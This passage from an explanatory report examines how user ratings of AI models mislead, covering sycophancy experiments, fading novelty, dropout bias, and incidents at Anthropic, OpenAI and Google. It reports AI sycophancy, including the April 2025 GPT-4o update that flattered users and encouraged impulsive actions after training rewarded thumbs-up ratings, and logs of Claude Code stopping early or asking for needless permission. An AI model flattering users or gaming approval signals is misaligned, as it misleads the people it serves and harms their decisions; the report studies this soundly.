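People rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. They also trusted the flattering source more. After the live chats, they were about one point more convinced on a seven-point scale that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair".

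The live chats resemble ordinary use most closely, but they are the weakest evidence that users reward bad answers. Nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and the critical chatbot had to disapprove regardless of the facts, so some participants may have rated it lower because it was unfair to them. In the imagined disputes, outside readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong, and participants still preferred the answer that took their side. The difference in rated quality was also larger, at 0.64 and 0.90 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.46 in the live chats.

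Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so they couldn't separate liking flattery from disliking criticism. Naveed and Fain (2026) included one in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, three instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and one given no such instructions. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions.

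| Version | Correct answers after repeated pressure |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

The accuracy figures come from questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. To apply pressure, Naveed and Fain added a simulated user who repeatedly challenged the model's answers and argued for an incorrect view. All four versions scored about the same on ordinary exam questions, where no user challenged them.

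The objective version received the lowest ratings. People gave it 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions, and found it less respectful and less trustworthy. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the version without special instructions, which already agreed with users 72% to 80% of the time on questions of opinion, where 50% would be neutral. Adding flattery may therefore fail to raise users' approval, while removing what is already there could lower it.

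Naveed and Fain's participants discussed matters of opinion and never saw the benchmark questions, so they were not knowingly choosing wrong answers over right ones. The objective version may also have had a colder tone, and the experiment can't separate the effects of tone and disagreement.

In a second study, 198 other people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had written to complain about the wrong pair of headphones. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and their final quality did not differ significantly between the four versions. The task may have been too easy for blunt feedback to make much difference.

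People can recognise flattery when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as far more sycophantic than the others ($d = 2.32$). If ratings follow a bell curve, a flattering chatbot's rating would be higher than another chatbot's about 95% of the time. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, rated quality differed by only about a third of a standard deviation, which corresponds to about 59%. A questionnaire that covers only whether an answer was good may therefore miss flattery that users could have reported.

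### Judgements that users can check

The METR developers were good at judging the code itself. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, three-quarters said they read every line, and more than half often made major changes. Their forecasts of how long each task would take were also fairly good, correlating at about 0.6 with the actual times. They had years of feedback to learn from in both cases, since bad code fails tests or draws complaints from reviewers, and developers can see how long a task took once they finish it.

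Users should be able to spot a wrong answer in a field they know, or tell whether a draft needs rewriting before they send it. They are also the best source on whether a model is tiring or pleasant to use. Users find it harder to judge advice about their own quarrels, because they have a stake in the answer and may never hear the other side. Outside their own field, they may accept a mistake stated confidently because they cannot recognise it.

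Time saved is especially hard to judge, because the comparison case never happens. A user who wants to know can copy METR's method on a small scale: write down the task and a forecast, flip a coin to decide whether to use AI, and time the work. If tasks vary as much as they did for METR's developers, the number needed for a reliable answer is about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2 \times 2.8 \times 0.62}{\ln r}\right)^2$$

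where $r$ is the time with AI as a share of the time without it, 0.62 is the spread of log times and 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If AI halves the time, about 25 tasks are enough. To detect a saving of 20%, the user would need about 240.

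## Studies over time: how novelty fades and what replaces it

Someone who times 240 tasks to find out whether a model saves them time will need months. By the end, they will know the tool much better, they may expect more from it, and the developer may have replaced the model. Any of these changes can alter their opinion, so their rating in the first week may be a poor predictor of their rating in the tenth.

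Four processes can change ratings over time. Fading novelty lowers them, and familiarisation usually raises them as users learn which requests work. Users' expectations can also rise, often because they have seen something better, and they then rate the same answer lower. The developer also changes the product whenever it updates the model or its harness.

Fading novelty and rising expectations both lower the ratings of a tool that hasn't changed, so they are easy to confuse. Novelty fades as a person uses the tool, but a better rival can raise expectations and lower ratings even among new users of the tool.

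### A simple model of ratings over time

A simple formula combines novelty and familiarisation:

$$\text{rating} = Q + N e^{-t/a} + L\left(1 - e^{-t/b}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the number of sessions a user has completed, and $Q$ is the rating the tool would get without novelty or practice. $N$ is the initial boost from novelty, which falls to 37% of its original size after $a$ sessions. $L$ is the most that practice can add to the rating, and users gain 63% of it in the first $b$ sessions.

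As an illustration, suppose two tools are rated on a seven-point scale, and both have $Q = 4.5$, $N = 1.2$, $a = 5$ and $b = 10$. Practice makes no difference to one ($L = 0$), but the other becomes more useful as people learn to use it ($L = 1.5$).

| Sessions completed | Tool with $L = 0$ | Tool with $L = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 5.8 |

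First impressions don't distinguish these tools. A study that ended after five sessions would show falling ratings for both, although the second tool's ratings would be at their lowest point and about to recover.

$Q$ is fixed in the formula, but rising expectations would lower it gradually and an update could change it overnight. Researchers can distinguish these causes from fading novelty by recruiting new users every month. If experienced users' ratings have fallen but newcomers still start at 5.7, fading novelty is the likely cause. If both groups' ratings change on the day of an update, the update is probably responsible. If each month's newcomers start a little lower although the tool is the same, expectations have probably risen.

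Software companies face the same problem when they run A/B tests. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes how novelty can make a new feature's early results look too good. Early results also understate the benefit of a feature that becomes more useful as people learn it. A company that ends its test after a week may keep a feature whose appeal would soon fade or drop one that people were just getting used to.

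### Ten sessions with a writing tool

*Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024) studied whether an AI tool still seems useful once people are used to it. Twelve PhD-level computer scientists used the tool ten times over three weeks to write "hooks", the opening posts of Twitter threads that explain a technical topic to the public. The tool, built on GPT-4, took them through seven steps, from finding an everyday example to finishing the text, and displayed the prompt behind each step so they could edit it.

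In interviews, eleven of the twelve users named the session by which they fully understood the tool, and the twelfth never reached that point. The eleven needed 4.27 sessions on average, or about an hour and a half of use. The average usefulness rating rose from 5.47 out of 7 before that point to 6.32 after it. Long and colleagues call this 0.85-point rise a 12.1% improvement because they divide it by the seven points of the scale. Relative to the earlier rating, the increase is about 16%.

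Ratings of the seven steps barely changed, but ratings rose from 5.07 to 5.87 for prompt editing and from 3.44 to 4.30 for saving and bookmarking ideas. Users had learned to tell the tool to stay on topic, write for teenagers or offer 20 suggestions instead of five. They edited only 89 of the 720 editable prompts, but a few good edits may be enough.

Long and colleagues conclude that prompt editing explains most of the improvement. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. A stronger test would be to hide the prompts from half the users and check whether their ratings rose less.

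They also conclude that there was no novelty effect, but judging by their figures, there may have been one. Usefulness ratings started at 5.82 but averaged 5.47 over the whole period before familiarisation, so they seem to have dipped before they rose, as they do for the second tool in the table. They then levelled off, at 6.03 in the second week and 6.06 in the third.

The user who never became familiar with the tool could also have caused the dip. This person worked on theoretical topics with few everyday examples, which were a poor fit for the tool, and all ten of their sessions counted as "before". If their average rating was 4 and every session had equal weight, leaving them out would cut the improvement from 0.85 to about 0.54 points.

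The other users chose their dividing lines afterwards, so those lines are also uncertain. They may have picked the moment when their sessions started to go well, which would produce a rise in ratings even if it was partly luck which sessions went well.

The study had no control group. Three weeks of practice could have made people better at writing hooks without any AI, and only the users judged whether the hooks improved. One of the researchers was present at four of the ten sessions, which may have made people more generous. The results show that a tool can keep its appeal for three weeks among people who want to do the task it supports, but not how often that happens.

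Ratings also rose in a much larger study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Ratings of its usefulness and competence each rose by about 0.14 points per session, whether or not the chatbot tailored its answers to the user. Ratings of how appropriate its answers were stayed flat, so people weren't giving higher marks for everything. Editing prompts can't explain this rise. People may have become better at explaining their problems or more comfortable with the chatbot, and five days may be too short for that comfort to wear off.

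### Friendly chatbots lose some of their appeal

The strongest evidence of fading novelty comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a four-week randomised trial with 2,028 British adults. The researchers made five versions of the same Llama model by adjusting its internal activity while it wrote, instead of instructing it to behave differently. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. Each participant talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

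In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points. The friendly versions lost 0.17 points per session, as expected if novelty fades. But the reserved versions gained 0.19 points per session as people warmed to them, which accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing. Tracking only the difference would have exaggerated how much appeal the friendly versions lost.

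The versions didn't differ in how helpful people found them, at the start or later. Novelty therefore affected how much people enjoyed a friendly chatbot more than how useful they thought it was. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics. People rated personal conversations 2.6 points more engaging in the first session, but that lead shrank by 0.22 points per session, which would erase it after about 12 sessions. Helpfulness ratings for personal conversations also fell relative to those for political ones.

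Kirk and colleagues warn that developers who train models on reactions to single conversations will overestimate how much people like a friendly model in the long run. Preference votes have the same weakness, because voters usually compare two answers they have just seen. Arena's finding that very positive answers beat neutral ones may therefore be weak evidence of which tone people would want after a month. Other advantages, such as headings that make an answer faster to read, may last longer.

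A field experiment on a live AI platform found that an effect on people's behaviour faded in a similar way. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports that a chatbot with a more personal manner increased the time people spent on the platform by 9.3% in the first six days. The increase fell to 6.4% in the next six and 2.6% in the six after that. However, the chatbot's effect on the number of sessions grew over the same period, and people used it for a wider range of purposes.

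The number of sessions suggests that people found more uses for the persona. But the sessions also got shorter, which could mean that people were bored or that they had learned to get what they wanted faster. Usage logs alone can't show which explanation is right, so researchers would also need to ask the users.

Ratings can also fall because users discover real faults. In a four-week trial of an exercise app, *Bloom* (2025), usability ratings fell both for people whose version included an AI chat and for the control group, so AI wasn't the only cause. The researchers suggest that novelty was wearing off, that continued use revealed problems, or both. Ratings fell further in the group with the chat, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of fitting an unpredictable language model into an app.

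### Robots, companions and earlier chatbots

The same language model can keep people more engaged in one product than in another. Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, gave 26 students daily exercises for managing stress and unhelpful thoughts over two weeks. Fourteen students did them with a small crocheted robot that spoke and moved its head, and 12 used a text chatbot. Both ran on GPT-3.5. Trained assistants read the transcripts and marked each reply as actively engaged or passive.

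| Share of actively engaged replies | First day | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, average | 84% | 90% |
| Robot, median student | 93% | 100% |
| Chatbot, average | 79% | 69% |
| Chatbot, median student | 89% | 85% |

The averages moved in opposite directions, and the difference between the two trends was statistically significant ($p = 0.03$). But the chatbot group's median changed much less than its average, so most of the fall probably came from a few of its 12 students losing interest. A robot is also a bigger novelty than a chat window, and two weeks may not be long enough for that novelty to wear off.

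Users' ratings of a new chatbot dipped and then recovered in *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The study recruited people who already used Replika or Character.ai, two AI companion apps, and had them talk with a plain new chatbot and rate it once a week for four weeks. In the first week, they rated it about as intelligent as their own companion. They rated it 0.81 points below their companion in the second week, 0.48 below in the third and 0.24 below in the fourth. Most of the other 21 measures followed a similar pattern.

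Hwang and colleagues think people at first judged the new chatbot by their experience with their own companion, and later formed a relationship with the new chatbot as well. But the dip came in the second session, when the chatbot first had access to earlier conversations. The design can't separate people's second impressions from the effect of that change.

The researchers also project that the new chatbot would match people's own companions on most measures after a few more sessions. The projection is speculative because it extends a U-shaped curve beyond the four weeks of data, and such a curve keeps rising even if people's opinions stop improving.

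Earlier chatbots were less able to hold people's interest. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Croes and Antheunis in which people had seven five-minute chats with a social chatbot over three weeks. Over time they liked it less and told it less about themselves, and they didn't come to see it as a friend. A later 12-week study of recent Replika users found that relationships formed gradually.

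Better technology may explain some of the difference, but the participants also differed. The Replika users had chosen the app themselves, and some had already used it for weeks, so people who disliked it immediately would have been unlikely to take part. Participants in the 2021 experiment used the chatbot the researchers gave them.

### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

Experiments that last a few weeks can't show how opinion changes over several years. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts written on Reddit's ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. They left out deleted posts, moderators' posts, and posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments.

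A program turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning. An algorithm called a sparse autoencoder then found 128 recurring themes in these lists and described each post by the few that fitted it best. A language model named the themes and labelled the posts. The researchers removed themes that were too general, too rare, or about images or product releases, which left 86. They tracked each theme's share of posts and tested whether it had a long-term trend or changed direction around one of twelve major model releases.

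Dai and colleagues found that people came to discuss ChatGPT as an ordinary product. They asked fewer basic questions, such as those about logging in, and posted more about organising or searching old chats. They compared ChatGPT with Google less often, and speculated less about future models and about how language models represent knowledge. Posts about programming and role-playing games also declined. However, posts about emotional attachment increased after the release of GPT-4o.

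Posts about an activity can decline on a forum while the activity is growing. Someone who uses ChatGPT for programming every day has no reason to announce it. Dai and colleagues point out that such posts may also have moved to specialised forums. Both explanations are consistent with ChatGPT becoming routine, but they leave open whether people were more or less satisfied with it.

Dai and colleagues also looked at 5,568 requests for help. Questions about how to use ChatGPT, or requests for guidance, fell from 61% of these in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025. Complaints that it wasn't working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. The researchers take this as a sign that users had developed firmer expectations, which ChatGPT sometimes failed to meet.

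The fall in how-to questions is enough to explain the rise in complaints as a share of all requests. Among requests other than how-to questions, complaints made up 44% in January 2023 (17% of all requests out of 39%) and 43% in November 2025 (32% out of 74%). This is good evidence of familiarisation but weak evidence of rising expectations.

However, most of the 89,346 users posted only once, and about half of each day's posts came from someone posting for the first time, so the growing familiarity was not that of the same people over time. The newcomers of 2025 may have known more than those of 2023 because they had seen colleagues use ChatGPT, or they may have asked ChatGPT itself their basic questions. Reddit users are also younger, more often male and better educated than the general public.

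The posts have two advantages over survey answers. Users chose what to write about, so the posts can reveal topics that nobody would have thought to include in a survey at the start. The forum also opened one day after ChatGPT launched, so the posts cover almost the product's whole history. However, they can't show how many users share a concern that a few people post about.

### What happens when dissatisfied users leave

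Average ratings can rise even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose ten people try a tool, and seven rate it 5.5 while three rate it 3. The average is 4.75. If the three unhappy people leave, the average rises to 5.5. In general, the apparent rise is

$$d\,(m_{\text{stay}} - m_{\text{leave}})$$

where $d$ is the share of people who leave, and $m_{\text{stay}}$ and $m_{\text{leave}}$ are the average ratings of those who stay and those who leave.

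The formula can show whether dropout is likely to explain a result. In the companion study by Hwang and colleagues, 110 people took part in the first week, 95 in the second, 91 in the third and 84 in the fourth. Between the second and fourth weeks, the new chatbot's average intelligence rating recovered by 0.57 points, while the group shrank by 11 people, or 12%. For dropout to explain the whole recovery, those 11 would have had to rate the chatbot almost five points lower than everyone else, which is very unlikely. Dropout also doesn't easily explain the dip in the second week, because losing dissatisfied people should have raised the average.

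Researchers can avoid comparing different groups by analysing only the people who finish, but this leaves out anyone who quit out of disappointment. Akbulut and colleagues took this approach in their study of relationship advice, in which 9.75% of those who completed the first session dropped out. Among those who stayed, usefulness ratings rose by about 0.56 points over the five sessions. To cancel that rise, the people who left would have had to lower their ratings by about five points each, far more than ratings in the study normally varied. Dropout therefore can't explain the whole improvement, though it may have exaggerated it.

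Dropout rates were similar whether or not the chatbot personalised its answers, which makes the comparison between the versions more trustworthy. The trend over time could still be misleading, because dissatisfied people could have left every group.

Kirk and colleagues had a similar dropout rate, with 89% of participants completing the month. They kept the ratings people gave before dropping out, so their engagement ratings come from 1,996 of the 2,028 participants. This uses more of the data, but it can't show what those who left would have thought later.

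Changes over time are much harder to judge when most participants miss part of a study. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) describes a five-day trial in which 28 doctors used an AI assistant and kept a diary. It found no significant change in how much time they thought the assistant saved, but the test included only the ten doctors who made an entry every day. Ten doctors are too few to rule out a moderate change. They may also have been the most enthusiastic, though some of the others may have missed an entry because they had a day off.

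Dropout can also bias results against a tool, as probably happened when developers who didn't want to work without AI stayed out of METR's second trial.

Outside experiments, the closest equivalent is retention, the share of people who start using a product in a given month and still use it some months later. Total use is a poor substitute because it can rise while many people leave. A service with 100 users that loses 40 and gains 50 still grows by 10%. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) describes how people adopted and used ChatGPT between July 2024 and September 2026, based on a sample of messages. Rising adoption in such data doesn't show whether the same people stayed.

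Public collections of conversations also can't show how someone's use develops, because they offer snapshots of behaviour without people's full histories (Karnam et al., 2026).

Even good retention figures should be interpreted carefully, because people may keep using a tool because their employer pays for it, or stop because they have finished the project they needed it for. Asking people for a final rating and their reason for leaving would distinguish those who were disappointed from those who no longer needed the tool.

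## Incidents in deployed products: what users noticed and what tests missed

Opinions of a tool can also fall because its developer has made it worse. In March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began to complain that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes it had made, which it explains in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

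All three changes were to the harness, and the models stayed the same. Anthropic found no problem with its API, which other companies' programs use to access the models.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
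| Limit on the length of answers | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code |

Reasoning effort controls how long a model thinks before it acts. At the high setting, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and explained why in a notice inside the program. Users could switch back, but most kept the default.

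Anthropic's tests had therefore detected this decline, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. Some complaints may also have come from people who had read the notice and expected worse answers. Such expectations can't explain complaints about the bug, which nobody knew existed.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so the model can later look up why it made an edit. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, to make resuming the session cheaper, but the program kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its earlier actions. The deletions also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored text, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

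This bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and daily use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find the cause.

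The length limit was a system prompt instruction that allowed at most 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic added it because the new Opus 4.7 was wordy, and several weeks of testing showed no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of tests. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

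A drop on one test can be due to chance, especially when a company runs many tests. This drop appeared with two models, which makes chance less likely. Anthropic doesn't report how many tests it ran or how large they were.

One user's records fit parts of this account. *Has Your AI Model Gotten Stupider?* describes logs that a user named Laurenzo kept of her team's work with Claude Code. The agent used to read code about 6.6 times per edit, but after February this fell to about 2.0. An agent that thinks less before acting might well read code less often, although the logs can't show why the change happened.

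Laurenzo also wrote a program to catch Claude Code stopping too early, avoiding responsibility or asking for permission it didn't need. It caught nothing in early March and about ten cases a day by the end of the month. This increase is harder to interpret, because the team's monthly bill rose from about $345 to $42,121. The article attributes the bill to repeated attempts, but a 122-fold rise probably also means that the team was using Claude Code far more. Heavier use would produce more violations even if Claude Code behaved no worse, though it would not by itself change the number of reads per edit.

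### The September 2025 incident

Anthropic had dealt with a similar wave of complaints the year before. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains that the earlier problems came from the systems that run the models. A routing error involving the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A misconfigured server corrupted some answers. For almost two weeks, a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, disrupted how Claude Haiku 3.5 picked its next word.

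Users could easily see some of these faults. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) mentions Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. The routing was also "sticky", so if one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and both groups could be right about the model they were using.

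Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's explanation of why its tests missed the decline. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it could still complete a test task after a bad step. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic says in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that detailed user reports helped it find the bugs.

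Anthropic wrote both accounts, and outsiders can't fully check them because only the company has its server records and internal test results. It has an interest in presenting the declines as accidents, but it also admits to mistakes that outsiders couldn't easily have proved.

Anthropic also wrote in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. But it lowered the default effort in Claude Code to gain speed, knowing that results would be slightly worse. The statement is consistent with that decision only if "models" excludes product settings. A Claude Code user who gets a worse answer has no reason to care whether the model or the setting caused it.

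### Why small declines are hard to detect

Suppose a model passes 80% of tasks and a change lowers this to 77%. To detect the difference, a developer could test the old version on one random sample of tasks and the new version on another. The number of tasks needed for each version is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. For 80% and 77%, the answer is about 2,900 tasks per version.

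A test with 500 tasks per version, the size of SWE-bench Verified, would have only about a 21% chance of detecting this decline. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 290 tasks per version, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. If Anthropic's 3% was a relative drop, from 80% to 77.6%, the number needed to detect it would rise to about 4,500 per version.

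Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce these numbers a great deal. Some tasks are so easy that both versions pass and others so hard that both fail, and neither kind says anything about which version is better. In a paired test, only tasks on which the versions differ count. If the old version alone solves a share $b$ of the tasks and the new version alone solves a share $c$, the number of tasks needed is about

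$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[b + c - (b-c)^2]}{(b - c)^2}$$

The difference in pass rates, $b - c$, is three points in every row below.

| Solved only by the old version | Solved only by the new version | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 430 |
| 6% | 3% | 780 |
| 18.4% | 15.4% | 2,900 |

In the last row, the two versions' results are unrelated, and pairing saves nothing. This could happen if every task were equally hard and the model's success on each were random. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so pairing usually helps. Running each task several times helps too.

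Individual users have far fewer tasks than a developer and almost never run the same one twice. If a model went from solving 80% of tasks to 77%, someone who gives it 20 tasks a day would see about 4.6 failures instead of 4, which nobody could notice reliably. Users also have bad weeks when the model hasn't changed. If a million people each give ten unrelated tasks a week to a model that solves 80% of them, about 33,000 will see at least half their tasks fail in any given week by chance alone. Anthropic began looking into the Claude Code reports in early March but found them hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback.

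A decline that looks small on average can be large for the people it affects. If a bug cuts the pass rate from 80% to 20% in 5% of sessions, the overall rate falls only to 77%, but users in those sessions see four in five tasks fail. Engineers who know which sessions to test can detect the drop with about ten tasks per version instead of 2,900. A specific report, such as "it forgets what it was doing after I come back from lunch", is therefore much more useful than many general complaints that the model has become stupid.

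Some faults can be found without statistics. Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted by InfoQ, noticed that Anthropic responded to the 2025 compiler fault with more evaluations and apparently not with unit tests, which check that one piece of code gives the right result. A direct check that the software picked the most probable words could have exposed the fault without a benchmark. Similarly, a check of how much reasoning remained two turns after an idle hour could have exposed the Claude Code bug, if it ran on the version customers had.

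The length limit is a different kind of problem because the software did exactly what Anthropic had told it to do, so the mistake showed only in the quality of the work. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, have more staff use the public version, and release changes gradually if they might trade quality for something else.

A company that releases a new version gradually can compare it with the old one among very many users, if it chooses at random who gets the new version. But real users' tasks don't come with an answer key, so the company has to rely on users' ratings and behaviour, which can favour the worse version.

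### The GPT-4o update that users liked in tests

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

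Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use prepared prompts instead of live users, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked with the model, a practice OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back based on these impressions alone, but went ahead because users had responded well.

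During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' thumbs score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the flattering answer gets the higher total when

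$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w$$

This is true for any $w$ above one third. Just above that value, the main signal still has more weight than the thumbs ratings, but training already favours flattery.

A thumbs-up records how a person feels about an answer just after reading it, when agreement is pleasant and any harm from it has yet to appear. Someone who is told that quitting their job is a brave decision may click the button long before finding out whether it was a good one. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The later experiments on sycophancy found the same short-term preference for flattering answers.

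Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the more general problem that a model may learn to exploit the quirks of the people who rate it instead of giving better answers. A/B tests can't easily detect this if they use the same kind of rating. OpenAI's test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings would be expected to do well on it, so the good result added little independent evidence that the answers were better. Testing with more users would have measured their approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the answers deserved it.

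Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks. OpenAI largely agrees, saying that the testers had noticed a problem that its measurements missed and that it should have paid closer attention to them.

The testers' warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was. They had not named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had already released several updates to GPT-4o's personality, and any of those might have felt slightly off to someone. If testers have doubts about most updates, those doubts are no reason to stop a particular one. To judge how much weight vibe checks deserve, OpenAI would have to compare the testers' comments on every update with what happened after release.

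Following up the testers' unease with a test designed for it would have been more useful. For example, OpenAI could have described the same dispute to the model from each side in turn. A model that tells both people they are right is flattering at least one of them. OpenAI had research on related behaviour, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability block a launch even if the A/B results were good. It would give more weight to interactive testing and release some updates first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, because it had not announced this one in advance. It planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help when people regret following bad advice, but people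 who never learn that the advice was bad can stay satisfied for years.

The two companies' problems call for different uses of feedback. Claude Code's users reported failures they could observe, such as an agent repeating itself, in a situation Anthropic's tests had not covered. Some complaints only reflect chance, however, so a developer that believes all of them will look for faults that don't exist. ChatGPT's users rated whether they liked an answer, which did not show whether it was good for them, so a developer that maximises approval may end up with a model that flatters its users.

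### A complaint without a confirmed cause

In autumn 2026, many people said that Google's Gemini had got worse. The technology site Android Authority asked its readers whether they agreed and received more than 1,200 votes. Over 60% said Gemini had got worse in recent months, just under 20% said it had not, 14.6% were unsure and 5.6% did not use it (Walker, 2026, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*).

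Readers chose whether to vote in the poll, and the page encouraged them to answer "yes". The poll appeared under the headline *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?* (Walker, 2026), below several complaints from Reddit and Walker's description of Gemini as "horrendous" in his car. It had no option to say that Gemini had improved. Roughly three people voted "yes" for every "no". Readers with a firm opinion would still have been evenly divided if those who thought Gemini had got worse were three times as likely to vote as those who thought it had not.

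Google had also just reduced many of these users' access to its models. Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits* (2026) states that, from October 9, people without a subscription could use only Flash-Lite, the lowest of three model tiers. Subscribers to the cheapest plan, AI Plus, lost access to the top tier, Pro. The app also gained low, medium and high effort settings. Someone moved from Pro to Flash would be right to find the answers worse, even if neither model had got worse.

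The poll opened on October 14, five days after the cut began. *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well* (Walker, 2026) describes an earlier poll in which just under 60% of more than 3,300 votes objected to the cut. Resentment could have made some of the same readers judge the answers more harshly. *Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon* (Li, 2026) reported on October 13 that subscribers to the more expensive plans were getting a new model. By November, readers who answered the same question could have been using quite different products.

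The October changes can't explain all the complaints, because some are older. Israel Hayom's *Is Google deliberately 'dumbing down' Gemini?* (2026) reported in August on users who complained of endless "Thinking..." messages, forgotten context and answers that switched from Hebrew to Arabic. Some suspected that Google was making the current model worse so that the next would look better. Others thought it was saving money by reducing the effort spent on each request, and a few claimed to have seen the effort setting fall from 1.0 to 0.5. Nobody has independently confirmed these claims, and Google had not responded when the article appeared. Reduced effort is a plausible explanation because Anthropic had reduced it in Claude Code, but that case is not evidence of what Google did.

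Some voters may have been comparing Gemini with Google Assistant, the older voice assistant that Google shut down in September 2026 and replaced with Gemini. Walker (2026) reports in *Survey shows dropping Assistant for Gemini was one of Google's biggest blunders* that only 13% of readers called the change an improvement. A driver may be right that Gemini is worse at giving directions than Assistant was, although Gemini itself has not become worse.

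These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Google changed a model or its default effort | Scores on fixed tasks in the app fall on a particular date, with the plan and settings unchanged |
| Users were moved to weaker models | Complaints rise after October 9 among free and AI Plus users but not on the other plans |
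| Resentment at the cut | The same users rate answers lower when they know the date, but not when it is hidden |
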